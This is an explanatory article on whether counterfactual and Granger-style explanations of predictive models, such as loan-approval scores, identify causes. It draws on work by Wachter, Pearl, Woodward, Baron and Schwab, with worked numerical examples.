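# Whether counterfactual and Granger-style explanations of model outputs are causal

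## Counterfactual explanations and the kinds of causal claim

A counterfactual explanation states how a predictive model's input would have had to differ to produce a different output, such as "With an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have got the loan." A Granger-style explanation, named after the economist Clive Granger, counts an input as a cause of the result if the model predicts less accurately without it. Banks, employers and hospitals use models whose inner workings few people can follow, and both kinds of explanation give a reason for a result without examining those workings. Both use causal language, saying that the loan was refused "because of" the income or that income "drove" the prediction. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether this language is accurate and, if so, what it describes.

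The disagreement has some practical importance because courts now have to decide what explanations people may ask for. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the resulting judgment, states that European data protection law requires an explanation of which personal data were used in such an assessment and how. The judges held that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, but that handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

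### Inputs, outputs and targets

Here, a predictive model is a function f that takes a list of inputs x = (x₁, x₂, …) and returns an output ŷ = f(x). An input is the value in a data field, not the fact it records. For example, a clerk who types 52,000 instead of 25,000 changes the savings input without changing the applicant's actual savings.

Engineers build a model to predict a real quantity, called the target and written y, and the model's output is written ŷ. A lender's target might be whether the borrower repays, in which case ŷ is the model's prediction of repayment, or the decision to approve or refuse the loan based on that prediction. If the lender refuses an applicant, nobody observes y, because there is no loan to repay.

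The same action can have different effects on a model's output and on its target. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid with a model whose inputs include symptoms. Taking cough drops may change the model's prediction, ŷ, from "infected" to "not infected" without changing the visitor's actual infection status, y.

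### The search for the nearest different input

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the definition that later work starts from. It defines a counterfactual explanation as having two parts. The first is that the model returned score p because certain variables V had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. The second is that the model would have returned p′ if those variables had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with everything else held constant. Anyone who can run the model can check the second part by entering the new values, but the "because" in the first part is disputed.

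For any one output there are usually a great many true statements of this form. Wachter and colleagues prefer those that alter the inputs as little as possible, and they borrow a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals for the ideal case, the "closest possible world" in which the output is different. Finding it is an optimisation problem, closely related to the one that engineers solve when they train a model. In training, the data stay fixed and the model's weights w vary, until the sum

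ℓ(f_w(x), y) + ρ(w)

over the training examples is as small as possible. Here ℓ measures the gap between the output and the recorded value of the target, and ρ is a penalty that discourages extreme weights. To find a counterfactual explanation, one holds the weights fixed and varies the input:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − ŷ′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the person's actual input, x′ is the candidate replacement, and ŷ′ is the desired output. Wachter and colleagues write the desired output as y′ and call it a target, but it is a value for the model to return, not a value of the real quantity y. The squared term measures how far the candidate's output is from ŷ′, d(x, x′) is the distance between the candidate and the original, and λ sets the weight of the squared term. As λ increases, the weighted squared term grows without limit for any candidate that misses ŷ′,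 so the minimum has to lie among the inputs that produce ŷ′, and the distance term selects the nearest of these. In practice, one solves for x′ with a modest λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to ŷ′. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points, which can lead to different solutions, and they suggest offering people more than one.

Everything now depends on what "near" means. A dollar of salary and a dollar of savings need not be equally large changes, and there is no natural exchange rate at all between a year of age and a point on an exam. The first suggestion in the paper is

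d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the inputs and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values on input k from the median value. A change then counts as small if it is small by the standards of how much people differ on that input. Adding up absolute differences, where one might have squared them, also tends to give solutions that alter only one or two inputs, and such solutions are easier to put into a sentence.

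A loan rule from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrates this. The rule computes a score, salary + 5 × savings, and approves the loan if the score is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000, which is $25,000 short, and is refused. Raising the savings input alone to $30,000 would bring the score up to the threshold, because each dollar of savings counts five times. So would raising the salary input alone to $100,000, or raising both inputs, for instance salary to $87,500 and savings to $27,500.

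Even with the rule and the applicant fixed, which of these is nearest depends on the other applicants and on how distance is measured. Suppose the median absolute deviation is $25,000 for salary and $10,000 for savings. The change in salary then has length 1 and the change in savings length 0.5, so the search returns "if your savings had been $30,000". If the deviation for savings is only $4,000, the same $5,000 change has length 1.25 and the search returns the statement about salary. If distance is measured by squared differences in raw dollars, the search returns a salary of about $75,962 together with savings of about $29,808, which hardly anyone would offer as an explanation.

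Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28, the network predicted a result well below average. The researchers searched for the nearest input with an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search raised the grade average to 5.3, far outside any sensible range, barely changed the LSAT score and switched the race to white. With distance weighted by median absolute deviation, it kept the grade average unchanged, raised the LSAT score to 33.5 and again switched the race.

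That second result is evidence that the network's output depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, race may still have mattered to the output even if an explanation leaves it unchanged. Similarly, an applicant under the loan rule who is told only about savings doesn't learn whether salary counts, though it does.

### Interventions and Pearl's three levels

The standard way to distinguish causal claims from claims about association is to consider an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. A reading of zero is normally excellent evidence that the boiler has no pressure, but if someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure in the boiler does not change.

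A structural causal model is a way of writing such knowledge down. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: background variables that factors outside the model determine, the variables that the model is about, one function for each of these that gives its value from its direct causes and from background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the espresso machine two equations will do:

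pressure := U₁
reading := pressure + U₂

U₁ stands for whatever sets the pressure (heat, water, the state of the valves) and U₂ for the gauge's error. The sign := means that the equations run in one direction, from causes to effects. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value. Forcing the needle to zero replaces the second equation with reading := 0 and leaves the first unchanged, so the pressure does not change. In the usual notation, P(pressure | reading = 0) is the distribution of pressure given an observed reading of zero, and P(pressure | do(reading = 0)) is the distribution after the reading is forced to zero.

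In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019), the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Association is about what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss too. Intervention is about what will happen if we act, such as how sales will change if a shop doubles its price. Old sales figures do not settle this, since the price may have been high in the past for reasons that also affected demand. Counterfactual questions are about how a case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different. An example is what Joe, who earns a certain salary after two years of college, would be earning if he had finished.

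The gauge example illustrates how the upper two levels differ. Suppose the pressure was 9 bar and the needle read 9.3. The counterfactual question is what the needle would have read on that occasion if the pressure had been 6. To answer it, we infer the background factors from what happened (the gauge was reading 0.3 too high), replace the equation for pressure with the value 6, and compute the result, 6.3. The interventional question is what the needle will read on some future occasion when we set the pressure to 6, and the answer is 6, give or take the gauge's usual error. The counterfactual answer is more precise because it uses what we know about the particular case.

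According to Pearl, answers at a higher level settle questions at lower levels, but not the reverse. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level do not settle every question at the levels above. For example, Kaddour and colleagues describe a model of a farm in which the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, both of which make the pavement slippery. Reversing the arrows, so that rain depends on slipperiness, gives a model that fits the same observations equally well. But the two models predict different results for an intervention such as greasing the pavement. The original predicts no change in the rain, while the reversed one predicts that rain becomes more likely.

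Some philosophers and logicians doubt that the line between the upper two levels is in the right place. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, and Pearl's reply that the two levels still differ in a strong technical sense. The paper partly agrees with Maudlin and defines the second level more narrowly than Pearl does. This dispute doesn't affect the loan example, where the boundary that matters is the one between association and the two levels above it.

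A lender's model trained on past loans is at the level of association with respect to the world. At best, it gives P(y | x), the probability of repayment among people with a certain salary and savings. If borrowers with $30,000 in savings repaid more often than borrowers with $25,000, the model will reflect that, whether the money helped them repay or was only a sign that they were careful. But the model is also a piece of software that can be run on any input, so one can intervene on its inputs even though its training data came from observation alone. Much of the dispute over counterfactual explanations arises because the model captures only associations in the world but is itself open to intervention.

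Two research communities use the word "counterfactual" for different things. In causal inference, as *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) describes it, a counterfactual is used to estimate how a given treatment affects a real outcome. In explainable AI, the outcome is the model's output, ŷ, which is specified in advance, and the task is to find a change that would produce it. The same paper lists the relationship in the first field as causal and in the second as correlation, yet it describes an explanation of the second kind as showing "what causes the model" to generate a prediction. By contrast, the paper that presents *counterfactuals*, a software package for producing such explanations, notes that most methods ignore causal relationships, so their results differ from the counterfactuals of Pearl and of the philosopher David Lewis.

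### Three things that "savings caused the refusal" can mean

If the lender writes that the refused applicant's savings were the cause of the refusal, that statement can express at least three claims, which need different evidence.

One causal claim is that the savings input made the model output a refusal. The model outputs a refusal when the savings field is 25,000 and the salary field is 75,000, and an approval when the savings field is changed to 30,000 and the salary field stays the same. This claim is about the model, so it doesn't depend on any facts about banks, jobs or borrowers, and it would be just as true if the savings figure were a typing error.

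Another is a claim about the applicant's circumstances, that having more savings would have changed other things in the applicant's life and the decision too. Here the savings are real money, so the other inputs may also change. Someone with $30,000 in the bank might feel able to give up a weekend job that pays $5,000 a year. The score would then be 70,000 + 5 × 30,000 = $220,000, and the output would still be a refusal, although the claim about the model would remain true. Other inputs can also affect savings, as salary does. Assessing this kind of claim requires knowing the rule and something about how the facts behind the inputs affect one another.

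The last claim is that savings affect whether people repay their loans. This claim concerns y, and it could be true even if the model had no savings field, since a cash reserve may well carry a borrower through a month without work. It could also be false even if savings predict repayment very well, if steady people tend both to save and to repay, and the money itself has little effect. In that case, an applicant who borrows $5,000 from a cousin for the week of the application would change the model's output without becoming more likely to repay.

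Research on recourse, meaning actions by which a person could get a better decision from a model, has given each of these claims a formal counterpart. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods. All three look for the change that takes the least effort, but each requires the change to meet a different condition. In the table, a is an action such as saving more, t is a probability set by the user, and the conditions use the loan example.

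| Claim about | Method | Condition on the change | Knowledge it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | counterfactual explanation | f(x′) = approval | the model f |
| the applicant's circumstances | causal recourse | P(ŷ = approval after a, given x and do(a)) ≥ t | f, and how the facts behind the inputs affect one another |
| repayment | improvement-focused recourse | P(y = repays after a, given x and do(a)) ≥ t | how those facts affect repayment |

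The first condition contains no do(a) because x′ is another row of data. The other two contain do(a) because they describe what happens when a person acts, and only the last includes y.

König and colleagues give the example of a firm that uses a model to screen applicants for a software job. The model treats both a master's degree in software engineering and heavy activity on the code-sharing site GitHub as signs that an applicant is likely to be well qualified. Studying for the degree makes a person better qualified, but GitHub activity is an effect of being qualified, and some tools generate daily contributions automatically. Either change can turn a rejection into an invitation, so either can appear in a true counterfactual explanation, but only the degree changes how qualified the applicant is. Researchers call an action "gaming" when it changes the prediction, ŷ, but not the actual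 outcome, y, and "improvement" when it changes y.

People who accept all of these distinctions can still disagree about whether a counterfactual explanation is causal, partly because they disagree about which claim an explanation must support. Those who say that changing an input reveals a cause of the output are making a claim about the model, and running the model is enough evidence for that claim. Defenders of Granger-style scores start from prediction error, which compares ŷ with y, so it is less clear whether their causal claim is about the model or the world. A third group holds that people ask for explanations in order to act, and that an explanation leaves out the causal part if it doesn't cover the applicant's circumstances or repayment. The most sceptical accept that the output depends on the savings input but deny that this dependence causally explains anything.

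## The view that changing an input reveals a cause of the output

The simplest defence of causal language in counterfactual explanations applies that language only to the model. On this view, if a tester turns the lender's refusal into an approval by editing only the savings field, the tester has found a cause of the refusal, just as someone who flips a switch finds a cause of the light going out. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make no claim about causes outside the computer, but argue that causes of this kind are easier to establish than causes in nature because anyone who can run the system can change its inputs and observe the new decision.

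The philosopher Sam Baron has developed this view in the most detail. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (2023), Baron responds to the 2021 review *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which Baron reads as leaving open whether counterfactual explanations identify causes or only spurious correlations. Baron accepts that a true counterfactual is not enough to establish causation. If you had not written the letter "a", you would not have written the word "party", but writing the "a" did not cause you to write "party" because it was part of writing the word. Defending the view therefore requires defining causation and then checking that counterfactual explanations satisfy the definition.

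### Woodward's definition applied to a model

Baron takes the definition from the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism, which explains causation in terms of what would happen if someone intervened. Let V be a set of variables that describes a system. X is a direct cause of Y relative to V if and only if at least one possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all the other variables in V stay fixed at some value. "Direct" means that the influence does not pass through another variable in V.

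To apply this to a predictive model, Baron represents each input by a variable that can take any value the field accepts, and the output by a variable with two values, the one the model returned (refusal) and the one the person wanted to know about (approval). Starting from the actual values, the tester changes one input, keeps the others fixed and reruns the model. If any value of that input turns the refusal into an approval, the input is a direct cause of the refusal. If the tester tries every value and the model still refuses, the input is not a direct cause.

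In Baron's example, a bank's model rejects an application from Sara, a single 25-year-old with an income of 60,000, savings of 20,000 and debts of 200,000. The bank gives her three counterfactuals: the model would have approved her if her income had been 4,000 higher, if her savings had been 4,000 higher, or if her age had been six years lower. Each changes only one field and reverses the decision, so income, savings and age all pass the test and are causes of the refusal. None of them is *the* cause, a phrase Baron reserves for the complete set.

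Woodward's definition lets the other variables stay fixed "at some value", as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, but Baron takes this to mean their actual values. The difference can change which inputs count as causes. Suppose a lender approves people only if they earn at least 50,000 and have never missed a payment, and an applicant earns 40,000 and has missed one. With the other field at its actual value, neither change alone produces an approval. If the tester may first clear the missed payment and hold that fixed, raising the income does produce one, so income counts as a direct cause. The looser reading identifies inputs that the model can respond to in at least one case. A refused applicant wants to know what made the difference in their own case. Baron's reading is closer to that question, which philosophers address with separate theories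 of actual causation.

### Why confounding does not arise

The usual obstacle to causal claims is confounding, where a common cause makes two things vary together although neither affects the other. For example, steady people might be more likely both to save and to repay loans, even if saving has no effect on repayment. Intervening on savings removes this misleading association because savings then no longer depend on steadiness.

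Researchers who study people can rarely carry out a clean intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions for one, and a tester who edits a field in a copy of the lender's software can meet all four.

| Condition on an intervention on X with respect to Y | How the tester meets it for the savings field |
|---|---|
| It is the only cause of X's value | The field holds what the tester types, whatever is in the applicant's account |
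| It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X | Typing in the savings field affects the output only through that field |
| Nothing that affects Y by another route causes it | The tester can work through a list of values drawn up beforehand |
| It leaves Y's other causes unchanged | The remaining fields keep their entries |

The output of a fixed deterministic model depends only on its inputs. Its structural equation is ŷ := f(x₁, …, xₙ), without the background term U that an equation for a borrower's repayment would need to account for unrecorded factors. If two runs differ in only one field, any difference in output is therefore due to that field.

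Even in a good experiment, a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment at the same time. *From What Ifs to Insights* describes this as the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it is why researchers generally estimate average effects over groups. The lender's software avoids this problem because it can process Sara's application twice, once as it stands and once with a higher income. The effect in her individual case is the difference between the two outputs, f(x′) − f(x), so it doesn't need to be estimated.

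Confounding in the training data does influence which function f the engineers end up with. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) uses the example of ice cream sales and drownings, which rise together. In a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales, raising the sales input causes the predicted number of drownings to rise, although the actual risk of drowning stays the same. The paper identifies conditions under which an effect inside the model matches a direct cause in the world, and warns that unobserved variables can prevent this match. Baron's argument doesn't need the match because it concerns the model's output, not the thing the model predicts.

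The argument holds only if the model stays the same between runs and always returns the same output for the same inputs. A tester must also be able to set the fields separately, which limits the argument when the software computes one field from another.

There is some disagreement about what to call the result. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) holds that many machine learning models implicitly induce a causal model, and that methods which vary the inputs uncover causal properties of it. But the paper denies that a counterfactual explanation is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. This distinction makes little difference for a fixed deterministic model, because there are no background factors to infer, so the interventional and counterfactual questions have the same answer.

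### Grouped inputs and the basic test

Baron then sets two tests for any method of explanation. A method passes basic certification if the information it gives is always causal, and complete certification if it always gives all the causes.

If each input is treated as a separate variable, many counterfactual explanations fail even the basic test because they change several inputs at once. Baron cites research that found that explanations with a single change are rare and that some change more than 20 inputs. In a second version of Sara's case, the bank tells her that the model would have approved her if her income had been 4,000 higher and she had been married. If neither change would have been enough alone, neither input satisfies the definition.

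Baron solves this by letting one variable stand for several inputs. Income and marital status become a single variable whose values are pairs, and the tester changes it from (60,000, single) to (64,000, married) while holding everything else fixed. The output changes, so the pair is a direct cause relative to this new set of variables, and Baron calls income and marital status parts of a cause. Any number of inputs can be combined this way, so every true counterfactual explanation identifies a cause.

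This definition may seem too easy to satisfy. If any two rows of data get different outputs from the model, a single variable that combines all the inputs on which they differ will satisfy it. The proof uses no fact about the model except that the counterfactual is true. Baron accepts even the extreme case, in which all the inputs depend on one another and a single variable has to represent them all.

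Philosophers had already raised a more general version of this worry. In *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2014) objects that interventionism lacks effective constraints on which variables an explanation may use. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) agrees that different variables can lead to different causal conclusions, but argues that some choices are better than others and proposes criteria for them.

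*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses total cholesterol, which is unsuitable as a cause because it can be changed in different ways that can have different effects. The loan rule from the previous section, which approves a score of salary + 5 × savings of at least $225,000, has the same problem if we describe the applicant by total money (salary plus savings). Adding $5,000 to the total produces an approval if the money goes into savings (75,000 + 5 × 30,000 = 225,000) and a refusal if it goes into salary (80,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 205,000). Baron's grouped variables avoid this problem because they keep every component separate, so setting one of them to a value is never ambiguous in this way.

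Irrelevant inputs are a more serious problem. Suppose the lender's form also has a field for shoe size, which the rule ignores. Changing savings to 30,000 and shoe size to 44 turns the refusal into an approval, so savings and shoe size together satisfy the definition of a cause. Baron's account counts an input as part of a cause if it belongs to a combination that is a cause. Taken literally, this makes shoe size part of a cause of the refusal, even though shoe size alone is not a cause. With ten inputs, if savings alone is a cause, all 511 larger groups that contain savings also qualify as causes.

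Fernández-Loría and colleagues deal with this by requiring an explanation to be irreducible, meaning that changing only some of its inputs would not have changed the decision. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) similarly requires that a good counterfactual explanation not be dominated by another, meaning one that achieves the same result using only some or all of the same variables. Shoe size is therefore excluded, because changing savings alone is enough to change the decision.

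Finding the nearest approved input guarantees that the changes are irreducible, at least with the weighted distance that Wachter and colleagues first suggested. Each changed feature adds to that distance, so if one change could be undone without losing the approval, the search would have returned that nearer input instead. A search that stops before finding the nearest input does not guarantee irreducibility.

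If explanations must be irreducible, the basic test rules some out. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a system with three yes-or-no inputs, all set to 1, which acts if the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ is at least 1. The score is 22. SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's score among its inputs, assigns 10 to A₃ and 6 to each of the other two. But setting A₃ to 0 leaves a score of 2, and the system still acts. The only irreducible explanation is A₁ together with A₂, so the input with the largest SHAP value is not a cause of the decision.

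The basic test is easy to pass, which is a reason not to treat passing it as a mark of quality. This is only a weak reason to doubt the causal claim, because for a fixed function, Woodward's definition requires little more than a true statement about what would happen if certain inputs changed and the rest did not.

### Causes that the nearest change leaves out

Counterfactual explanations fail the complete test because they favor small changes. Under Woodward's definition, an input is a cause if changing it to *any* value, however remote, changes the output, but the search returns only the nearest values that do, so it can miss causes.

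Baron's proof needs only three rows of data. The first is the person's actual row. The second differs from it only in X₁ and results in an approval. The third differs from it only in X₂, by a larger amount, and also results in an approval. The search returns the change to X₁ because it is smaller, so the explanation omits X₂, even though both inputs are causes.

In Sara's case, the model might approve her if she had no debt, but not if she had any. Debt would then be a cause of the refusal, but a search for small changes would miss it, because clearing 200,000 of debt is a far bigger change than earning another 4,000. Giving her several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, makes missing a cause less likely but still possible. Allowing groups of inputs to count as causes makes the task harder, because there are then many more causes to miss.

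The omission may not matter much for Sara. But Baron's other applicant, Alex, suspects that the bank's model refused him because of his race, and he wants to contest the decision. The bank has deliberately chosen a distance measure that counts any change to the race field as larger than a change to other fields that would also reverse the decision. The nearest change will therefore never involve race, even if the model used race to refuse him.

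For example, suppose Alex has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, and the bank uses the loan rule but adds 25,000 points when the race field has one particular entry, which Alex's form does not have. His score is 200,000. Changing the race field alone would raise it to 225,000 and get him the loan, and so would raising his savings to $30,000. If the change in savings has length 0.5, as in the earlier example, and the bank gives a change of race length 10, the search returns "if your savings had been $30,000". That statement is true and names a genuine cause of the refusal, but Alex can't learn from it that changing the race field alone would also have got him the loan.

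A bank could produce the same result with good intentions. Many designers exclude changes that people can't make, because telling someone to be younger is of little use. Fernández-Loría and colleagues let users set a penalty for changing each input, and give the example of a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. An infinite penalty on changing gender keeps gender out of the explanation, however strongly it affects the score. Baron points out that such a filter nearly guarantees that the explanation will omit protected characteristics when they are causes.

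Limiting the claim to the model makes it clearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement, *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*, discusses the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring, which is unclear because "changing" whether someone is female could mean several different things. Changing an entry in a race field has only one meaning, so Alex can show that it altered the decision without settling what it would mean to change a person's race. But limiting the claim to the model also makes a negative result less informative. If the bank deletes the race field and relies on postcodes that closely track race, no test of the race field will find an effect.

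### Two lists and their cost

Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first contains every input that was a cause on its own or part of a cause, with a guarantee that none is missing. The second contains counterfactual explanations chosen, as they are now, for being small, plausible and practicable.

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what they could change to get a better one. The list of causes is for the first two purposes, and the second list is for advice on what to change. The list of causes would be poor advice for Sara, who can't pay off 200,000 or become six years younger. The second list can leave out race or age without misleading anyone, because the first list includes them if they were causes. Baron expects the first list to be long and suggests putting it in a searchable database, where Alex could look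 up race.

Compiling it takes a lot of computation, and Baron leaves open whether this is feasible. Read literally, the procedure goes through every way of dividing the inputs into groups. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten inputs and about 52 trillion ways to divide 20. Most of that work is redundant, because the effect of changing one group doesn't depend on how we divide the inputs that stay fixed. Testing each possible group once is enough, which means 1,023 groups for ten inputs and 1,048,575 for 20.

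Those figures would be manageable if each input had only one alternative value. But a group of five inputs with ten possible values each has 100,000 combinations. To cover every group, the tester has to run the model on every possible row, which means 10¹⁰ rows for ten inputs and 10²⁰ for 20. At a million rows a second, ten inputs would take just under three hours and 20 would take about three million years. Income and savings have far more than ten possible values, so testing them would take even longer.

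Fernández-Loría and colleagues avoid most of this by choosing a single replacement value for each input in advance, such as the population average. Each group then needs only one run. For models with many inputs, that is still too many runs, so they use a search that first tries the changes that lower the score most and stops after 30 rounds by default. These shortcuts can miss inputs that matter. For example, if Sara's debt matters only at zero, replacing it with the average debt will not reveal this.

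The tester also cannot safely skip every group of fields that contains a known cause, because irreducibility has to apply to particular changes rather than to groups of fields. Suppose the bank's bonus for race is 10,000 points instead of 25,000. Changing only the race field leaves Alex at 210,000, and raising only his savings to $28,000 brings him to 215,000. Neither is enough, but the two changes together bring him to 225,000, which is. Race is then part of a cause, but a tester who had already found that savings of $30,000 are enough, and so skipped every combination involving savings, would miss it.

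A single run can establish that an input is a cause, but if the input accepts any number, no finite number of runs can rule out an effect at some untried value. A little algebra can rule it out for a rule as simple as salary + 5 × savings, but doing so for a large neural network would require some analysis of its internal workings, which counterfactual explanations were meant to make unnecessary.

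Alex, however, doesn't need the full list to answer his main question, which is whether race alone was a cause of his refusal. Someone with access to the model has to run it once for each alternative entry in the race field, leaving the other fields unchanged.

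## The view that an input is a cause if removing it worsens the prediction

A Granger-style score, like Alex's test of the race field, comes from rerunning a model with part of its input altered. But Alex looks for a change in the output, ŷ, whereas the score measures a change in the prediction error, so computing it also requires the true value of the target, y. The idea began as a way to find causes among measurements taken over time. Its defenders argue that its assumptions, which are doubtful for an economy, are safe to make about a model.

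### Granger's definition

In 1956 the mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed that one series of measurements causes another if past values of the first improve predictions of the second. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, quote Wiener's example of the temperatures in Boston and Albany. Weather there generally moves from west to east, so Albany's temperature this morning should help predict Boston's later.

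Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, turned this idea into a definition. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and let U − X be the same information without the series X. Then X causes Y if

σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X)

where σ² is the variance of the error that the best predictor of Y makes with the information after the bar. In words, X causes Y if we can predict Y better with everything we know than with everything except X.

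Nobody can collect all the information in the universe, and Granger calls this part of the definition "completely unreal". The testable version replaces U with a chosen set of relevant series and considers only linear predictors. With two series, the test compares two regressions:

without X:  Yₜ = Σ aⱼYₜ₋ⱼ + eₜ
with X:  Yₜ = Σ cⱼYₜ₋ⱼ + Σ bⱼXₜ₋ⱼ + e′ₜ

Here Yₜ is the value of Y at time t, and the sums run over earlier times. The coefficients are those that minimize the variance of the errors, e and e′. If past values of X improve the prediction, at least one bⱼ differs from zero and e′ has a smaller variance than e. With limited data, adding a series nearly always reduces the errors slightly, so researchers also test whether the reduction is larger than chance would produce.

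In *Granger Causality*, Ding, Chen and Bressler measure the strength of X's influence by ln(var(e) / var(e′)), where e is the prediction error without X's past and e′ is the error with it. The strength is zero if X doesn't help. Suppose predicting Boston's temperature from its own past gives an error variance of 16, and adding Albany's past temperatures lowers this to 9. The strength is then ln(16/9), or about 0.58.

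A worse prediction after removing an input identifies that input as a cause only if the data include every relevant variable and causes come before their effects.

The weather example shows why the data must be complete. A cold front reaches Albany first and Boston some hours later, so Albany's temperature helps to predict Boston's even if neither city's temperature affects the other's. Granger calls this "spurious causality" and says it can arise whenever the data omit a series that causes both of the others. Ding and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to include the third series in both regressions and see whether X still improves the prediction. This works only if someone has recorded the third series. Amblard and Michel point out that nobody can check whether the data omit a relevant variable that is still unknown, and that new measurements can overturn an earlier conclusion.

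The order of events can also be hard to see in the data. If X affects Y after one day but the records are two days apart, cause and effect seem to happen together. Granger suspected that many apparently instantaneous effects in economics would disappear if people recorded the variables more often.

Granger's definition also applies only to series with some randomness in them. If Y rises by exactly 2 every day, its own past predicts it perfectly. X then has no error to reduce, so it can't count as a cause of Y.

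### The attentive mixture of experts

*Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts* (Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen, 2018) applied this test to neural networks. An input takes the place of the series X, and the target takes the place of Y. The test then measures how much worse the network would predict the target if it had every input except that one.

The network consists of small networks called experts, each of which reads only one input or one group of inputs. Expert i produces a contribution cᵢ, and another small network gives that contribution a weight aᵢ. The output is the weighted sum, ŷ = Σ aᵢcᵢ. Ordinary training doesn't optimize the weights to measure how important each input is, although they look like a natural measure because each expert reads only its own input. The weights can collapse, with one expert getting a weight of 1 and all the others 0.

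To prevent this, the researchers train a set of auxiliary predictors alongside the main network. One of them receives information from all the experts, and each of the others receives information from all but one. If ε_X is the error with all the experts and ε_X∖i is the error without expert i, the contribution of expert i is

Δεᵢ = ε_X∖i − ε_X

Dividing each contribution by the total gives each expert's share of the credit, and an extra term in the training objective pushes the weights towards these shares. This is quite close to Granger's pair of regressions, because the predictor that lacks an input is trained to predict as well as it can without that input.

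Schwab and colleagues contrast their Granger-style method with those based on Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing credit among the members of a team. SHAP uses these values to divide the model's output among the inputs, whereas the Granger-style method divides the reduction in error. The Granger-style method also needs only one extra predictor per input, while the older Shapley methods for regression need a model for every possible subset of the inputs.

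One of their experiments used data on the activity of 100 genes in 801 people with cancer. The researchers trained the network to distinguish five types of cancer, then searched the medical literature for evidence of the ten gene-cancer links it weighted most heavily. They found support for all ten. When they trained the same kind of network without the Granger-style term, the weights collapsed and the literature supported only two of its top ten links. The literature supported eight of the top ten links from SHAP and eight from LIME, another popular method, which makes many small changes to an input to find what the output is sensitive to. It supported all ten from random forests, a much older kind of model with its own measure of importance.

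In another experiment, a model predicted the next month's demand for prescription items in England. With the extra term, the weights matched the Granger-style shares much more closely (r² was 0.84, against 0.19 without it), but the average percentage error rose slightly, from 33.1% to 33.9%.

### CXPlain

The attentive mixture of experts requires building the model in a particular way, so it can't help a bank explain a model it already has. Schwab and Karlen (2019) removed this requirement with *CXPlain*, short for "causal explanation". The method leaves the existing model f unchanged and only needs to be able to run it.

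The procedure first runs the model on all the inputs and computes the error, ε_X = L(y, f(X)), where L is the model's own measure of error. It then masks input i and runs the model again to get ε_X∖i. Masking means replacing the value with zero, if zero has no special meaning for that input, or with the average over the data set. Schwab and Karlen suggest that a method which takes account of how the input's values are distributed might be more principled. The score is the same difference as before, Δεᵢ = ε_X∖i − ε_X, and dividing by the sum of the differences gives the normalised score:

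ωᵢ = Δεᵢ / Σⱼ Δεⱼ

Suppose a lender's model uses salary and savings to predict the probability of repayment. For a borrower who repaid (y = 1), the model gives a probability of 0.9 with both inputs, so the squared error is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Masking savings lowers the probability to 0.6 and raises the error to 0.16, while masking salary lowers the probability to 0.8 and raises the error to 0.04. The scores are the increases in error, 0.15 for savings and 0.03 for salary, which normalise to 83% and 17%.

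A new applicant hasn't repaid or defaulted yet, so there is no y from which to compute an error. CXPlain therefore trains a second model, the explainer, on past cases to predict the normalised scores from the inputs alone. Training brings its predictions closer to the computed scores by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Schwab and Karlen say that where y is known, people can use the computed scores directly, without the explainer.

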